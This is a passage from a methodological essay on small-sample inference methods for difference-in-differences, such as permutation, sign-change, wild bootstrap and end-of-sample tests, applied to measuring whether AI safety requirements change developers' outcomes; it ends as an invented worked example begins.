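The wild bootstrap applies to regression models. It may therefore suit imputation estimators, which come from a regression on not-yet-treated observations, better than Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which combines many separate comparisons. *Inference with Modern Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Mizushima and Powell, 2025) tested fictitious laws on state unemployment rates using several of the newer estimators. According to Karim and colleagues, the paper found that the default tests' rejection rates are often too high when few clusters adopt. For imputation estimators, both the wild cluster bootstrap and a permutation test brought the rejection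 rate much closer to 5%.

This is good evidence that a staggered design doesn't rule out the wild bootstrap. But an imputation estimator probably wouldn't avoid the problem that arises when only one developer adopts.

### Correct rejection rates and low power

Brewer, Crossley and Joyce (2017), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences Revisited*, argue that the literature has worried too much about false positives. They tested for effects of fictitious laws on women's earnings in US states from 1979 to 2008, with half the states adopting on one date. They used two simple corrections that Stata applies by default. One multiplies the residuals by roughly $\sqrt{H/(H-1)}$, and the other takes the cutoff from the t-distribution with $H-1$ degrees of freedom.

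With the corrections, the rejection rates for 50, 20, 10 and 6 states were 4.6%, 3.9%, 3.9% and 5.3%. Without them, the rate for six states was 23%. The corrected rates stayed close to 5% in artificial data with stronger or weaker correlation over time and with more extreme errors.

How well these methods work depends on the balance between adopters and non-adopters. With ten states, the corrected test rejected 4.6% of the time with four adopters, 7.1% with three and 13.7% with two. The wild cluster bootstrap with the null imposed rejected 5.3% of the time with three adopters, but only 2.4% with two. A comparison of five AI developers with four would be well balanced, so a simple correction might be enough if all the adopters started on the same date. A comparison of one or two early adopters with all the other developers would not be well balanced.

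Brewer and colleagues see low power as the real difficulty. With six states, three of which adopt a law that raises earnings by 5%, the test would find a significant effect only about 18% of the time. It would miss even a 10% effect more than half the time, and 80% power would require an effect of about 16%. These figures come from 30 years of data, far longer than any series on AI developers' safety practices.

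Brewer and colleagues recommend making the estimate itself more precise. *Feasible generalised least squares* estimates how strongly each year's shock carries over into the next, then transforms the data to remove that carry-over before estimating the effect. The analyst still clusters the standard errors, in case the model of the shocks is wrong. They report substantial gains in power, often with as few as ten periods, and rejection rates that stay close to 5% even with few groups.

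Ordinary regression can lose power as the series gets longer. Weiss found the same for several of the newer methods for staggered adoption. A likely reason is that averages in a longer series cover more distant years, so states have had more time to drift apart for unrelated reasons.

The safety index has four editions, which is too few for this approach. Monthly results from a fixed set of test prompts could form a long enough series within a year, if someone had started collecting them well before the requirement took effect.

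## Corrections that learn from developers that did not adopt

With a single adopter, the jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap fail because one company's data can't show how far its outcome might have moved by chance. Researchers can estimate this from companies that did not adopt, provided their outcomes normally move about as much as the adopter's. Conley and Taber based a method on this idea in 2011, and several later corrections modify it.

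### Borrowing the non-adopters' errors

Suppose we summarize each developer by the change in its average outcome from before the adoption date to after. Let $W_j$ be developer $j$'s error, the part of its change that comes from neither the requirement nor the industry-wide trend. If developer 1 is the only adopter and there are many non-adopters, the DiD estimate is close to the true effect plus $W_1$, because the non-adopters' errors average out.

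Nobody can observe $W_1$. But each non-adopter's error is roughly the gap between its own change and the non-adopters' average change, and the analyst can calculate those gaps. If the adopter's error comes from the same distribution, the gaps show how large it is likely to be. Alvarez and colleagues give Conley and Taber's p-value for the hypothesis that the effect equals $c$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat W_j| \ge |\hat\tau - c|\},$$

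where $\hat\tau$ is the estimated effect, $\hat W_j$ is non-adopter $j$'s gap, and $N_0$ is the number of non-adopters. The p-value is the share of non-adopters whose gap is at least as large, in either direction, as the distance between the estimate and $c$.

The method requires many non-adopters, and errors that are independent across companies and have the same distribution. The errors don't have to be normal, and a company's outcome can stay high or low for long periods, since each gap already reflects that persistence. With several adopters, the analyst repeatedly draws that many gaps at random and averages each set.

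An invented example shows why the last condition matters. The compliance rates of seven non-adopters change by −6, −3, −2, −1, 0, +1 and +4 points, an average of −1, and the adopter's rate changes by −8, so the estimate is −7 points. The non-adopters' gaps from their own average run from −5 to +5. None is as large as 7, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. That is far too strong a result for eight companies, because even if the requirement did nothing, the adopter would be further from the non-adopters' average than any of them at least one time in eight.

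### Reassigning the adoption dates

A permutation test avoids the impossible zero by counting the actual data as one of the possible outcomes. To test for no effect:

1. Estimate the effect with the actual adoption dates.
2. Pretend that other developers adopted on those dates, and estimate the effect again.
3. Repeat this for every possible assignment of the dates.
4. Calculate the share of all assignments, including the actual one, whose estimate is at least as far from zero as the actual estimate. This is the p-value.

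To test for an effect of −5 points instead, the analyst first subtracts −5 from the adopters' outcomes after adoption.

Conley and Taber noticed that their method becomes equivalent to a permutation test as the number of non-adopters grows. Alvarez and colleagues show that a small modification makes the two identical. The modified test keeps the rejection rate at or below 5% with any number of non-adopters, as long as errors are independent and have the same distribution at every developer. In the example, pretending that the company with the +4 change had adopted gives an estimate of +6.7. The actual estimate of −7.0 is the largest of the eight in absolute value, so the p-value is 1/8, or 12.5%.

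With one adopter and $N_0$ non-adopters, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(N_0+1)$. Alvarez and colleagues therefore put the minimum at ten non-adopters for a test at the 10% level and twenty at the 5% level. Nine and nineteen are enough if a p-value equal to the level counts as significant. In late 2023, when Anthropic was the only company with a published framework, the eleven later publishers and about ten other companies could have provided about 21 non-adopters, but no one was measuring them all. Only four non-adopters have safety-index grades, so the smallest possible p-value for a single adopter using those grades is 20%.

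The limit depends on how many ways there are to hand out the dates:

| Adoption pattern | Possible assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 developers | 8 | 12.5% |
| 3 of 8, on one date | 56 | 1.8% |
| 3 of 8, on three different dates | 336 | 0.3% |
| All 8, on one date | 1 | 100% |
| 6 of 8, on one date (the White House Accord against Amazon and Microsoft) | 28 | 3.6% |
| 5 of 9, on one date (the balance in the 2026 safety index) | 126 | 0.8% |

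If all eight developers adopt on one date, the actual assignment is the only possible one, so the test cannot be done. When the two groups are equal in size, swapping them gives the same estimate with the opposite sign. With four adopters and four non-adopters, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, rather than 1/70. With three of each, it is 10%.

Staggered dates lower the limit, but by less than the table suggests. Six of the 336 assignments give the three dates to the same three adopters, just in different orders. If the dates are close together, those six give similar estimates, and even a large effect may produce a p-value nearer to 6/336 (1.8%) than to 1/336.

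In *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, MacKinnon and Webb (2020) give the smallest adopter's date to the smallest cluster in each new set, the next smallest adopter's date to the next smallest cluster, and so on. This leaves 56 assignments in the staggered case. They also tried assigning the dates at random and found little difference. They suggest, as a rough guide, that permutation tests might be viable with two adopters and 21 non-adopters, but not with three of each.

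Assuming normal errors removes the limit. In the example, a t-test that assumes normal errors with the same variance at all eight companies gives a p-value of 8.4%. That figure depends on the tails of the error distribution, and seven non-adopters are too few to estimate their shape.

### Whether the dates could have gone to anyone

One of two ways to justify a permutation test is to treat the companies' outcomes as fixed and their adoption dates as random. Athey and Imbens (2022) analyse staggered adoption this way. The approach needs no assumption about how shocks at different companies are related, which is useful in an industry where companies copy one another. Alvarez and colleagues warn that methods of this type need many adopters and many non-adopters if they rely on normal approximations. The permutation test, however, works with a single adopter, provided the analyst knows how likely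 each assignment of adoption dates was.

Nobody knows how likely each AI developer was to adopt first, but the probabilities were surely not equal. Suppose Anthropic had an even chance of being the first to publish a framework. A test that accounted for this could never give a p-value below 50% for the period when Anthropic was the only adopter, because the actual assignment had a probability of one half. Falsely assuming that all 22 companies were equally likely to go first would make a p-value of 4.5% possible.

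MacKinnon and Webb advise building everything known about the assignment into the test. For the frameworks, an analyst might shuffle publication dates only among the three companies that published before the Seoul summit and, separately, among the nine that published after it. With monthly dates, this leaves 6 × 72 = 432 assignments, which is plenty. The test still assumes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have published in any order. If Anthropic's framework is the only one of interest, the restriction leaves just three assignments.

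The other justification treats the adoption dates as fixed and assumes that errors have the same distribution at every company. It can hold even if Anthropic was certain to adopt first, as long as Anthropic's outcome would have varied like the other companies' without adoption. This is Conley and Taber's assumption, and it seems more defensible for AI developers, though it is still strong. Neither justification helps if companies adopted because their outcomes were already improving, since that violates parallel trends and biases the estimate itself.

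### When adopters are larger or more volatile

Adopters often differ from non-adopters. California's law, for example, applies only to large developers. A large company with many models might have steadier average results than a small one, and a company that overhauls its training methods every few months might have more erratic results.

MacKinnon and Webb measured how much such differences matter by simulating datasets of 4,000 observations in 40 clusters with no true effect, usually 100,000 times per design. They compared a permutation test on the estimated effects (the coefficients) with one on the t-statistics. In one set of simulations, cluster sizes ranged from 32 to 246 observations. In another, the clusters were equal in size, but the adopters' errors had a different standard deviation from the non-adopters' errors.

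| Adopters | Test on coefficients | Test on t-statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all clusters | Correct | Correct |
| From the ten smallest clusters | Rejects too often | Too often with one adopter, slightly with two, too rarely with more |
| From the ten largest clusters | Rejects too rarely | Rejects too rarely |
| Errors twice as large as non-adopters' | Far too often, improving very slowly with more adopters | Same with one adopter, better with more, still too often with eight |
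| Errors half as large | Far too rarely, improving very slowly with more adopters | Same with one adopter, better with more, still too rarely with eight |

Small clusters have noisier averages, so a small adopter can easily produce a more extreme estimate than the typical non-adopter, and the test treats this noise as an effect of the policy. A large adopter's estimate is less noisy than the comparison implies, so the test misses real effects.

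The correct rates in the first row are averages over many random draws of adopters. We learn little from them about a particular study, because the analyst knows which companies adopted. MacKinnon and Webb compare this to a two-stage gamble that is fair at the outset but clearly good or bad once the first stage is over. Alvarez and colleagues add that a single adopter is always unbalanced on any yes-or-no characteristic that varies across companies. If some developers are American and some are not, the lone adopter must be one or the other, so it cannot match the mix. Alvarez and colleagues also lean towards judging a test by how it performs given the companies that actually adopted.

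Dividing the coefficient by its standard error doesn't help when there is only one adopter. If clusters are equal in size, the test on t-statistics and the test on coefficients rank the possible assignments in the same order and give the same p-value. With more adopters, the t-statistic reflects some of the adopters' volatility, but the test has less power. MacKinnon and Webb compared the power of the two tests with 3 adopters among 20 clusters, 6 among 40 and 12 among 80, all equal in size. The test on coefficients was substantially more powerful, and it still had a visible advantage with 80 clusters.

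Unequal volatility can seriously distort a test's error rates. A rough calculation assumes normal errors, one adopter and an unlimited number of non-adopters. If the adopter's standard deviation is 1.25 times the non-adopters', a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 12% of the time, rising to 33% if it is twice as large. If it is half as large, the test gives a false positive only about once in 11,000 studies, but an effect must be nearly four of the adopter's standard deviations to be detected half the time.

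Differences in the number of observations per cluster, which these simulations examined, are less of a problem in studies of AI developers, because an analyst can run the same number of prompts on every company's models. MacKinnon and Webb also found that cluster size mattered less when clusters had more observations or more strongly correlated errors. But running the same number of prompts does not reduce differences in the size of company-wide shocks.

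MacKinnon and Webb reanalyzed the effect of repealing bans on contraceptive sales, which Illinois and Colorado did in 1961, earlier than other states. By 1965, women in those two states were 12.5 percentage points less likely to have taken the pill than a comparison with other states would predict. The clustered t-statistic was −5.4, which would normally be overwhelming evidence, but the wild cluster bootstrap with the null imposed gave a p-value of 0.55. Both methods were expected to be unreliable with only two adopters among 47 states. The permutation tests gave p-values of 0.063 for the coefficient and 0.056 for the t-statistic, which is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level.

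The other example, which Conley and Taber had also studied, concerns merit scholarships in ten states. College enrolment rose by an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The permutation p-value was 0.117 for the coefficient and about 0.03 for the t-statistic. MacKinnon and Webb trust the lower p-value because the test on t-statistics tended to reject slightly too rarely in their simulations. They conclude that the scholarships had an effect. That test is well suited to ten adopters among 51 jurisdictions but poorly suited to six adopters and two non-adopters, where the standard error rests on very little information about the non-adopters.

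Learning from non-adopters uses scarce data efficiently if errors have the same distribution for all developers. Alvarez and colleagues simulated 30 non-adopters and between two and ten adopters, in a setting where four corrections all had the right rejection rate. Their permutation version of Conley and Taber's method had more power than the other three, including Hansen's jackknife with its adjusted cutoff. That advantage comes entirely from assuming that errors have the same distribution, which was true by design in the simulation.

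### Adjusting for size, timing and volatility

Ferman and Pinto (2019) try to repair the comparison when volatility depends on something the analyst can observe, such as size. Alvarez and Ferman describe the standard case, in which each outcome is an average over $Z_j$ individuals and the variance of a cluster's error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(W_j) = A + \frac{B}{Z_j}.$$

Here $A$ is the part that stays the same regardless of the number of individuals, and $B$ governs the part that averages out. The analyst estimates $A$ and $B$ from the non-adopters' gaps, then rescales each gap to the size it would have if that non-adopter were as large as the adopter. The rest of the method is the same as Conley and Taber's.

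For AI developers, $Z_j$ could be the number of test prompts. In the earlier example of a company-wide shock, the noise in a measured rate was 5 points with 100 prompts and about 3 points with 10,000. If an analyst ran 100 prompts on each non-adopter and 10,000 on the adopter, the method would shrink the non-adopters' gaps by about 40% before the comparison.

This correction needs many non-adopters. Alvarez and colleagues note that Conley and Taber's method can be modified to be exact with few non-adopters, but that the same modification doesn't make the rescaled version exact. The variance is estimated from squared gaps, and with normal errors the standard deviation of a squared gap is about 1.4 times its average, so four or even ten gaps are too few to estimate both $A$ and $B$ reliably. Rescaling also doesn't correct for differences in volatility that are unrelated to the chosen characteristic.

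Staggered adoption adds a complication because the relevant error depends on the adoption date. A company that adopts in September 2023 has different "before" and "after" periods from one that adopts in February 2025. Alvarez and Ferman extended both methods to this case in 2023. They apply each adopter's before and after periods to every company that never adopts, which gives a separate set of gaps for each adopter. The same non-adopter appears in several sets, so the adopters' estimated effects are correlated, and the method allows for this. It can also produce a band that covers the whole path of effects over time with a chosen probability.

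The extension uses only companies that never adopt, both to estimate the effects and to judge the errors. Leaving out companies that have not adopted yet makes no difference in the theory, which assumes few adopters and an unlimited number of non-adopters. It would make a large difference among framework publishers, because later adopters are the best comparison for the early ones. Alvarez and Ferman say that analysts can include later adopters before they adopt, but don't work out the details.

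They also point out that the doubly robust version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method loses its double protection when there are few adopters, so its results depend on having the right model of how outcomes change. This is another reason to be cautious about the method that did well in the simulations based on Hawaiian health providers.

As Alvarez and colleagues explain, Hagemann's test for a single treated cluster requires the researcher to set an upper limit on the ratio of the adopter's variance to the smallest variance among the non-adopters, instead of estimating that ratio. The test is valid if the true ratio is below the limit, even if there are few non-adopters and the effect itself varies at random. The t-test by Lau and Li uses a similar kind of limit.

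Researchers can also use the test to find how large the ratio of the adopter's standard deviation to the non-adopters' must be before the result stops being significant. As a simplified example, suppose the estimated effect is three times the standard deviation of the non-adopters' changes, there are many non-adopters, and errors are normal. The effect stays significant at the 5% level until the ratio reaches 3/1.96, or about 1.5. Readers can then judge whether the adopter is likely to be that much more volatile, which doesn't seem far-fetched for a company that has just rebuilt its training process.

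Hagemann's test is probably the most transparent way to use non-adopters when there are only a handful, because the analyst states the doubtful assumption as a number that others can dispute. But the test also requires each cluster's average outcome to be approximately normal. Averaging over thousands of prompts makes the prompt-level noise approximately normal but has no such effect on a company-wide shock, so the analyst has to assume that the shock is normal.

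### The meaning of a rejection when effects differ

The methods so far mostly assume that the requirement changes every adopter's outcome by a fixed amount, because we can't use non-adopters to estimate how much its effect varies. Alvarez and Ferman (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Prediction Intervals, Tests of Sharp Nulls and Inference*, ask what we can still conclude from these methods when the effect depends partly on chance.

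Their main illustration is a programme of technical assistance for farmers that only helps in bad weather. An AI counterpart would be a testing duty that matters only when a developer trains an unusually dangerous model. Suppose this happens a quarter of the time, and the duty then lowers the compliance rate by 8 points. The average effect is −2 points, but in a study of one adopter the effect will be either −8 points or zero, so no analysis of that adopter's data can recover the average.

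A permutation test can still test the *sharp null hypothesis* that the requirement changed nothing for any adopter in any circumstances. If the analyst treats adoption dates as random, the hypothesis also covers the non-adopters. Variation in effects is not a problem for this test because there are no effects under the sharp null. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that the requirement did something, but not that it helped on average, because the sharp null would also be false if the requirement improved one company's models and worsened another's by the same amount.

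Analysts may instead want to know the effect that occurred at these companies in this period, which Alvarez and Ferman call the *realized effect*. This could be more useful to a regulator evaluating one company's compliance. A sufficient condition for the same tests to be valid for the realized effect is that the effect is unrelated to what would have happened without the requirement. The condition is plausible if the effect varies because some testing teams are more competent than others. It fails in the example above if dangerous models also comply with more harmful requests when nobody tests them.

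Targeting the realized effect also changes which permutation test is preferable. With few adopters, a test on t-statistics is generally not valid for this target, because differences between the adopters' effects enter the standard error under the actual assignment but not under most reassignments. The test on coefficients avoids this problem when there are many non-adopters. When there are few, Alvarez and colleagues show that even this test needs the adopters' effects to be equal, because many reassignments put some real adopters in the comparison group. An analyst therefore can't protect against both unequal volatility and unequal effects just by changing the test statistic.

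A *prediction interval* meets a weaker standard. It must contain the realized effect in 95% of repeated studies overall, but not for every size of effect, so it might cover small effects nearly always and large ones too seldom. Alvarez and Ferman show that an interval can meet this standard even if the effect is related to what would have happened without the requirement. The analyst can build the interval by testing every possible value of the effect and keeping those that the test doesn't reject.

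For the eight companies in the example, the 87.5% prediction interval runs from −13.7 to −0.3 points. A 95% interval would include every possible value, because the p-value cannot fall below 12.5% with one adopter and seven non-adopters.

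## Corrections that learn from the adopters themselves or from earlier periods

If adopters and non-adopters differ in volatility, the non-adopters' errors are a poor guide to the adopters'. Researchers can instead measure how much the effects differ between adopters, if there are several, or how much an adopter's outcome moved before the requirement existed, if the record is long.

### Flipping the signs of the adopters' effects

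Suppose a requirement did nothing, so each adopter's estimated effect is pure error. If an error is as likely to be positive as negative, the effects −6, −5 and −4 were no more likely to turn up than −6, +5 and −4. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2016), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, turn this idea into a test. For DiD it works as follows:

1. For each adopter, take its change after adoption and subtract the non-adopters' average change over the same periods.
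2. Average these separate effects.
3. Flip the signs of some of the effects and average again. Do this for every possible combination of signs, including the original one.
4. Calculate the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the actual average. This is the p-value.

To test for an effect of −5 points instead of zero, the analyst first subtracts −5 from every adopter's effect. Adopters can have different start dates, because each has its own before and after periods.

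With $N_1$ adopters there are $2^{N_1}$ combinations of signs. Flipping every sign gives an average with the same absolute value as the original, so the p-value can't be lower than $2/2^{N_1}$.

| Adopters | Combinations of signs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

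The test therefore needs at least five adopters to reject at the 10% level and six at the 5% level, as Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in a user's guide to the method, *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*. California's SB 53 probably covers five to eight developers, so whether the test could find a significant effect of the law depends on how many companies exceed the compute threshold.

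With six adopters, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031 and the next is 4/64, or 0.063. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level if and only if all six effects have the same sign, whatever their size. For the same reason, the 95% confidence interval runs from the smallest of the six effects to the largest. If the effects are −9, −7, −5, −4, −3 and +1, the average is −4.5, but the interval runs from −9 to +1, and one company's one-point rise is enough to make the result insignificant.

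Alvarez and colleagues show that with few adopters and a growing number of non-adopters, the wild bootstrap with the null imposed becomes equivalent to the sign-change test in some settings. This equivalence explains why that bootstrap almost never rejected the null with one adopter in MacKinnon and Webb's simulations.

### What the sign-change test allows

The test doesn't require developers to be equally volatile. An erratic developer's error may be large, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative. The effect can also vary at random, for example because some testing teams are better than others, as long as that variation is symmetric too. Permutation tests across developers generally can't allow for unequal volatility or random variation in the effect. Cai and colleagues prove that dividing the average by its standard error leaves the p-value unchanged, so researchers don't have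 to choose between the two statistics.

Researchers usually defend symmetry by arguing that each company's effect is an average over many observations and therefore close to normal. Canay and colleagues justify it differently when records are short. If a company's average errors before and after adoption are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric whatever that distribution is. Using equal numbers of periods before and after adoption makes this assumption more plausible, though Canay and colleagues acknowledge that it may be strong.

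### A strict framework and a weak one

The test breaks down if effects differ in a predictable way. Suppose three developers adopt strict frameworks that lower their compliance rates by 8 points, while three adopt weak ones that change nothing, so the average effect is −4. If the analyst tests the true hypothesis that the average is −4, the strict adopters' estimated effects will tend to lie below −4 and the weak adopters' above it. Because the signs of these differences are predictable, flipping them doesn't show what chance would produce.

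With normal errors and a standard deviation of 4 points at every company, the six estimated effects rarely all fall on the same side of −4. The test rejects the true hypothesis about 0.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all six true effects were equal. Its power to reject the hypothesis of no effect is 35% if every framework lowers the rate by 4 points, but only 12% with the mixture of strict and weak frameworks.

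The error can be in the opposite direction if the strict adopters are also the steady ones. Suppose three steady companies have effects of −6 points with a standard deviation of 1, and three erratic ones have effects of −2 points with a standard deviation of 10. The test then rejects the true average of −4 about 7% of the time.

This problem is likely with published frameworks, which differ widely in strictness. It doesn't affect a test of the sharp null hypothesis, but that test doesn't provide a confidence interval for the average effect.

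### Shared non-adopters

The test also assumes that the adopters' estimated effects are independent, but step 1 measures every adopter against the same non-adopters. If the non-adopters happen to get worse, every adopter appears to have improved. With equal error variances, the correlation between any two adopters' estimated effects is $1/(N_0+1)$, where $N_0$ is the number of non-adopters. This is negligible with a hundred non-adopters but not with a handful.

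For the White House Accord, with six signatories compared against Amazon and Microsoft, the correlation is one third. If errors are normal and the accord has no effect, all six estimated effects will have the same sign 18% of the time, which leads a 5% test to reject. For the five adopters and four non-adopters graded in the 2026 safety index, a 10% test would reject about 15% of the time.

Canay and colleagues suggest dividing the non-adopters among the adopters, so that each adopter has its own comparison companies. If there are fewer non-adopters than adopters, the adopters are divided among the non-adopters instead. The number of signs to flip equals the size of the smaller group. With five companies in one group and four in the other, there are four signs and the smallest possible p-value is 12.5%. With six and two, there are two signs and the minimum is 50%. When there are few non-adopters,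 the analyst must therefore choose between a test with too many false positives and a test that can't reject.

Even with enough non-adopters, the result depends on which developers are compared with which. Experiments sometimes settle this in advance, for example by pairing similar schools and treating one school in each pair, but no one has paired AI developers this way. Alvarez and colleagues recommend dividing the clusters into groups in many different ways and combining the results into a single p-value.

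An analyst could also do without non-adopters. In a reanalysis of a study of China's Great Famine, Cai and colleagues needed a separate estimate for each province, which is impossible if the model also includes a constant for each year, so they replaced those constants with a linear trend for each province. For AI developers, an analyst would measure each adopter's departure from its own earlier trend. But any sudden change across the industry would then look like an effect of the requirement, and it would distort the estimates for all adopters that started on the same date.

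### t-tests for a few groups

When there are few adopters, the sign-change test uses little more than the signs of their estimated effects. A t-test can reject the null hypothesis with fewer adopters because it assumes these estimates are normally distributed.

Ibragimov and Müller proposed the simplest version in 2010. As *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes it, the analyst estimates the effect separately in each group, averages the estimates, and calculates a standard error from their spread. The cutoff comes from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. The method relies on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, discussed in *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (2021), that the t-test, which normally requires equal variances, remains valid for independent normal estimates with unequal variances. According to Canay and colleagues, the result holds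 at any significance level up to 8.3%, and up to 10% with 14 or fewer groups.

Suppose three adopters' effects are −6, −5 and −4 points. The average is −5 and its standard error is 0.58, so the t-statistic is −8.7 and the p-value is 1.3%. If the effects are instead −9, −5 and −1, the average is still −5 but the p-value is 16%. The sign-change test gives a p-value of 25% in both cases.

With two adopters, the cutoff for significance is 12.7 standard errors. For an average effect of −5 points to be significant, the two adopters' estimated effects must be within about 0.8 points of each other. If company-wide shocks typically move outcomes by 4 points, estimates that close would be mostly luck.

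When the adopters' variances differ widely, the t-test rejects a true null hypothesis too rarely. In simulations with eight groups, Canay and colleagues found that its rejection rate could fall well below 5%, while a version of the sign-change test that breaks ties at random stayed at 5%. When half the groups were ten times as noisy as the rest, the sign-change test was better at detecting small effects and the t-test was better at detecting large ones. With equal variances, the t-test was slightly more powerful.

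The 2010 test also requires independent estimates, so it has the same difficulty with shared non-adopters. Ibragimov and Müller's 2016 version compares two groups instead and includes the non-adopters' spread in the standard error. Its degrees of freedom equal the size of the smaller group minus one, as *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) explains. This version is valid only for certain combinations of group size and significance level.

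With five adopters and four non-adopters, the cutoff is 3.2 standard errors and the interval extends roughly 2.1σ either side of the estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of each company's change for reasons unrelated to the requirement. Hansen's adjusted jackknife gave 1.6σ for the same comparison. With six adopters and two non-adopters, the interval extends roughly 10σ either side. If σ is 4 percentage points, that is 40 points, which is too wide to be useful for a compliance rate that starts at 20%.

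Alvarez and colleagues cite a management experiment with 11 treated units and 7 untreated ones as a suitable application. Each unit's before-and-after change was an average over many periods, so treating it as normally distributed was reasonable. Averaging over prompts alone wouldn't justify that assumption for AI developers, because company-wide shocks don't average out across prompts.

For a single adopter, the t-test by Lau and Li uses the non-adopters' spread, along with a limit $\rho$ on the ratio of the adopter's standard deviation to any non-adopter's. It divides the estimated effect by the standard deviation of the non-adopters' changes. For many common significance levels and group sizes, the cutoff is

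$$t_{N_0-1}\sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{1}{N_0}},$$

where $t_{N_0-1}$ is the usual cutoff from the t-distribution with $N_0-1$ degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of one adopter and seven non-adopters, the estimate of −7 points is 2.2 of the non-adopters' standard deviations. The 5% cutoff is 2.6 if the adopter is no more volatile than the others and 5.0 if it may be twice as volatile, so the result isn't significant under either assumption.

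Hagemann's test needs more companies. Lau and Li calculate that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 14 non-adopters if the adopter may be twice as volatile as all but one of them.

### Comparing the adopter with its own past

The other source of information is the adopter's own record. For each period, the analyst predicts what the adopter's outcome would have been without the requirement and calculates the *gap* between the actual outcome and the prediction. If the requirement had an effect, the gap after adoption should be unusually large compared with the gaps before.

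*Synthetic control*, an alternative to DiD, uses a weighted average of the non-adopters to predict what the adopter's outcome would have been without the requirement. The weights are chosen to match the adopter's outcomes before adoption. Suppose the adopter's compliance rate was 20%, 18% and 17% in three earlier periods, while one non-adopter had 24%, 22% and 21% and another had 16%, 14% and 13%. Giving each non-adopter a weight of one half reproduces the adopter's earlier rates exactly. If the non-adopters' rates after adoption are 20% and 12%, the predicted rate for the adopter is 16%. An actual rate of 11% then implies an effect of −5 percentage points.

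The *end-of-sample test* ranks the gap after adoption among all the gaps. If only the last of $T$ periods comes after adoption, the p-value for no effect is the share of the $T$ gaps at least as large as the last one in absolute value. Alvarez and colleagues trace the test to Andrews's work on sudden changes at the end of a data series, which other researchers later applied to synthetic control and DiD.

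This test doesn't assume that the adopter is as volatile as the other companies, or that the companies' errors are independent. It also works with few non-adopters. But it does assume that, without the safety requirement, the last gap would have come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and that gaps far apart in time are nearly unrelated.

Synthetic control can violate this by fitting the past too closely. With ten non-adopters and four earlier periods, there are more weights to choose than outcomes to match. The gaps before adoption may be close to zero by construction, and an ordinary gap afterwards will look extreme.

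*An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2017) proposes a conformal test that deals with overfitting. The analyst assumes that the requirement had no effect and fits the prediction to all the periods, including the one after adoption. Overfitting then shrinks every gap in the same way, so the ranking remains fair. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, the test is exact with any number of periods if their order carries no information. If outcomes are correlated over time, the test is approximately valid when the record is long.

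The p-value of either test can't be lower than $1/T$. A 5% test therefore needs 20 periods, 19 of them before adoption, and a 10% test needs 10. Adding companies or prompts doesn't lower this limit.

### Whether AI outcomes are stable enough

The safety index has far too few editions for these tests. SB 53 took effect between the third and fourth editions, so the smallest possible p-value is 25%. The index has appeared about every six months, so 20 editions would take about ten years. By then the indicators and the graded companies would have changed many times.

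A monthly series of test results would reach 20 periods in under two years, but results from different months are not independent if they come from the same model. Suppose a company replaces its model every five months, and the gap depends only on the model. The 19 months before adoption cover four models. If the requirement starts with a fifth model and has no effect, that model still has a one-in-five chance of having the largest gap. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them 20% of the time. Measuring weekly would lower the smallest possible p-value but not the false positive rate.

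Counting each model as one period would fix this, but the analyst would then need 20 models measured on the same prompts. Even then, the early models may be a poor guide to the recent ones. If gaps are independent and normally distributed but twice as variable after adoption as before, a 5% test with 20 periods gives a false positive about 30% of the time. Changes in training methods or model capabilities could easily cause a shift of that size. If compliance rates instead approach zero across the industry, gaps shrink, and the large gaps of earlier years can hide a real effect.

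A pre-release testing requirement can only change behaviour through the next model, so the first outcome under the requirement always coincides with a new model. With only one adopter, no ranking of past gaps can separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of the new model.

### How much power each method has

When several methods seem valid, power can help decide between them. One simulation by Alvarez and colleagues compared the permutation test across developers with Hansen's jackknife, the sign-change test, and Ibragimov and Müller's 2016 t-test. The permutation test had the most power with 2, 5, 6 and 10 adopters. As the theory predicts, the sign-change test never rejected at the 5% level with 2 or 5 adopters.

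The simulation doesn't cover the case of only one adopter, or any method that uses earlier periods. A simpler calculation covers the case of one adopter. It assumes unlimited non-adopters, the same effect at every adopter, and normal errors with the same standard deviation σ. The table shows how large the effect must be for each test to have 80% power at the 5% level.

| Adopters | Permutation across developers | t-test on adopters' effects (2010 version) | Sign-change test |
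|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8σ | Cannot be calculated | Never rejects |
| 2 | 2.0σ | 11.5σ | Never rejects |
| 3 | 1.6σ | 3.3σ | Never rejects |
| 5 | 1.3σ | 1.7σ | Never rejects |
| 6 | 1.1σ | 1.4σ | 1.8σ |

If σ is 4 points and there are six adopters, the smallest detectable effect is about 4.6 points with the permutation test, 5.8 with the t-test and 7.2 with the sign-change test. The t-test is modestly less sensitive than the permutation test with six adopters, but far less sensitive with two or three.

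The permutation test's advantage still depends on adopters and non-adopters having the same error distribution. With six adopters and many non-adopters, it seems reasonable to give up some power to avoid that assumption. With two or three adopters, the permutation test is the only one of the three methods with much chance of detecting a realistic effect.

For a single adopter, the alternative is the end-of-sample test. With 20 independent and equally variable periods, the test reaches 80% power when the effect is about three times the standard deviation of a single period's gap. This is similar to the 2.8σ in the table, but σ there is the standard deviation of a before-and-after change, which is usually smaller if the change averages over several periods.

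## A worked example: one small data set under each correction

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight developers each receive a safety score out of 100 before and after three of them adopt a requirement on the same date.

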